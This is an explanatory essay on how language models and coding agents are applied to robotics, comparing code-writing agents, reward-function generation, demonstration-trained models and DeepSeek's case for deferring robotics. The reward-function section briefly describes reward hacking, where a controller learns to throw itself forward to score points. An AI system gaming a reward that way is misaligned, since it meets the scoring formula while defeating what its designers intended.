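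Better coding was evidently not the main reason that GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher robot rating than GPT-6 Astra. The average coding percentile rose by only 7 points between the two models, from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317. On this index, 400 points mean ten times the odds of outscoring a rival, so the odds rose about sixfold. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose by 20 points, but the robot rating rose by only 70, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

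Playground suspects that labs have started training their models specifically for robots, but it has no direct evidence. It also sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in the subject. In its index, general-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model built only for robots, but they are still slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of one test with real robots, the best language model fully completed one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task.

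### Training a controller instead of writing one

Some movements are too fast or complicated to program by hand. A model can instead write a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does, and use it to train a controller by RL in a simulator. For a walking robot, the formula might add points for forward speed and subtract points for leaning over. If the formula doesn't also penalise falls, the robot may learn to throw itself forwards, which is a form of reward hacking.

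Eureka, a 2023 system from Nvidia and university researchers, automated this work. GPT-4 read the simulator's code, wrote several reward functions and revised them based on how well the resulting controllers performed. Its reward functions outperformed human experts' on 83% of 29 tasks, and a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, also set how much to vary friction and other physical properties during training, so that the controller would work on a real robot.

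Newer coding agents can run the whole process. In one *Embodied First Exam* task, agents had to play football with two simulated humanoids, using only what the robots sensed. In 20 attempts, the agents had a graphics chip, training software and an example of how to use it. They trained a controller in 17 of these attempts and won 4 of the 20. In another 20 attempts without this help, they wrote the walking movements by hand and never won. Training seems to work better for this kind of skill, although the example may also have helped.

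*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) moved the process onto real robots. People first helped the agents build a way to reset the scene and check the result, using a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. The agents then proposed training methods, tried them on the robots and kept improving them without human help. The robots reached a 99% success rate on delicate tasks such as putting pins into narrow holes and cutting a cable tie.

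That rate includes up to eight retries, so if attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only about 40% of the time on each attempt could also reach 99%. But a robot that keeps correcting itself until a pin goes in is useful, and on the pin task the researchers asked for 50 successes in a row. It is more worrying that all three agents they compared learned to push a T-shaped block into position in a simulator, but two failed with the real block because friction and other conditions varied between attempts.

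### Project Fetch

Coding models can also help people use robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four and let only one use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

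The team with Claude had its biggest advantage in connecting a computer to the robot's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. The team without Claude believed false information online and needed a hint from the organisers. But the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre a second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. The program did what it was written to do and would have passed a software test. Two teams are too few to measure Claude's effect precisely, and neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

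In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in a laptop and approved Claude's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It wrote a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

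But Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot into position behind the ball, then knocked the ball with too little control. People using a handheld controller had managed the task after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so the task is possible in code. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics. The improvement on the software side therefore probably came from general training, as a coding-first lab would expect. The experiment gives little evidence about the physical side, because the dog came with its own walking controller.

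### Robots that learn from demonstrations

The main alternative is to train a model directly on examples of physical work. A person operates a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A vision-language-action model, which usually starts as a model pre-trained on images and text, then learns to predict the movements from the images and an instruction. It gets its general knowledge from the same kind of pre-training as language models and its physical skill from the demonstrations.

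Demonstrations take a lot of work to collect. For the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 100 simulated household tasks, the organisers supplied 20,000 demonstrations, totalling about 1,950 hours. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on them in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. It met 39% of the goals on average, with at least 75% on 13 tasks and none on 8.

The team gave 14 of the tasks to GPT-6 Astra instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, Astra scored 0.639 on these tasks and the trained model scored 0.108. The comparison favours Astra because the team chose tasks on which the trained model was weak and Astra had mostly done better in trials. Astra had also practised each task beforehand with restarts, feedback on its goals and human demonstrations, so like the trained model it relied on people showing it what to do. The simulation paused while Astra reasoned.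 A typical attempt took about 17 times as long as it would have in real time and cost tens of dollars.

Models trained on demonstrations are faster, but many perform poorly when conditions change. Fu and colleagues compared their code-writing agent with π0.5, a well-known model of this kind that had learned to handle certain objects on request. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, π0.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time and the agent about 16%. When the researchers only swapped the objects' positions, π0.5 did slightly better than the agent. Neither system did well, but the agent had no training on these tasks.

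Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a newer demonstration-style model, in November 2026. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), on real robots it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from 0% for the earlier model, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. It can also fold clothes, a kind of soft material that every language model in the humanoid test failed to handle, although the robots and conditions were different.

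In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running the model picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers with 96% success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or the robot's speed. A 4% failure rate could stop a production line every few minutes.

That trial combined two models, one that followed the overall job and another that moved the arms and hands. ENPIRE's agents found a similar division of work on their own, in which a program moved the hand to just above an object and a demonstration-trained model grasped it. But when Larchenko and colleagues let Astra rescue the trained model in the middle of a task, they could not attribute any gain to the rescues, partly because control then returned to a model that couldn't do the next precise step. For now, language models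 are better at deciding what to do in an unfamiliar situation, while demonstration-trained models are better at quick, practised movements.

### Liang's case for leaving robots until later

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has the strongest reply to the physical objection. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes minutes of an investor meeting that leaked online in late July 2026. In them, Liang calls world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence. He expects robots to become capable eventually, but thinks AI research will start improving itself first and the resulting systems will then solve robotics. In 2024 he still thought AGI might need contact with the human world.

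On this view, today's poor results with laundry don't count against starting with code. Coding doesn't have to teach a model how cloth behaves if it leads to a much better AI researcher that can work that out later. People who are blind or severely paralyzed can be brilliant scientists, so high intelligence doesn't require every physical skill. The coding agents that connected to a robot dog in minutes and ran their own robot experiments are early examples of what Liang has in mind.

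Liang's plan can work only if automated research first speeds up enough to produce new abilities, which remains uncertain. The research also has to produce a better way of learning. Liang considers learning the most important unsolved problem and told investors that his team doesn't yet know the solution. A system that needed 20 hours of demonstrations for every household task, as in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, would be impractical however well it wrote code.

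Robots would still need physical data, which could come from existing video, simulators or new recordings. Existing video is plentiful, but it doesn't record how hard a hand is pressing. Simulators are cheap, but they have to reproduce friction and soft materials well enough for skills learned in simulation to work in reality, and checking them requires measuring real objects. Companies can also pay for new recordings. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that the robot maker Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year on people who film themselves doing chores, and that its robots' success rate has already risen sixfold.

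Robots could collect the rest. The 100 million attempts that would take one robot 570 years would take 10,000 robots about three weeks. That is expensive but not absurd, provided the robots can reset their own scenes, check their own results and seldom break anything. ENPIRE's agents managed the first two after people helped with the setup. But learning didn't speed up in proportion to the number of robots. Going from one robot to eight cut the time to learn the block-pushing task from about five hours to two, and the agents' use of computing grew much faster than the number of robots.

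Better AI could reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them well, and could design hands with a better sense of touch. Astra had no sense of touch in the household tasks and had to judge from camera images and finger positions whether it was holding anything. But factories would have to build the new hands, and no one would know how long they lasted until robots had worn them out. Liang may be right that robots can wait, but a lab that waits will start collecting physical experience later than Google and Figure, which have already begun.
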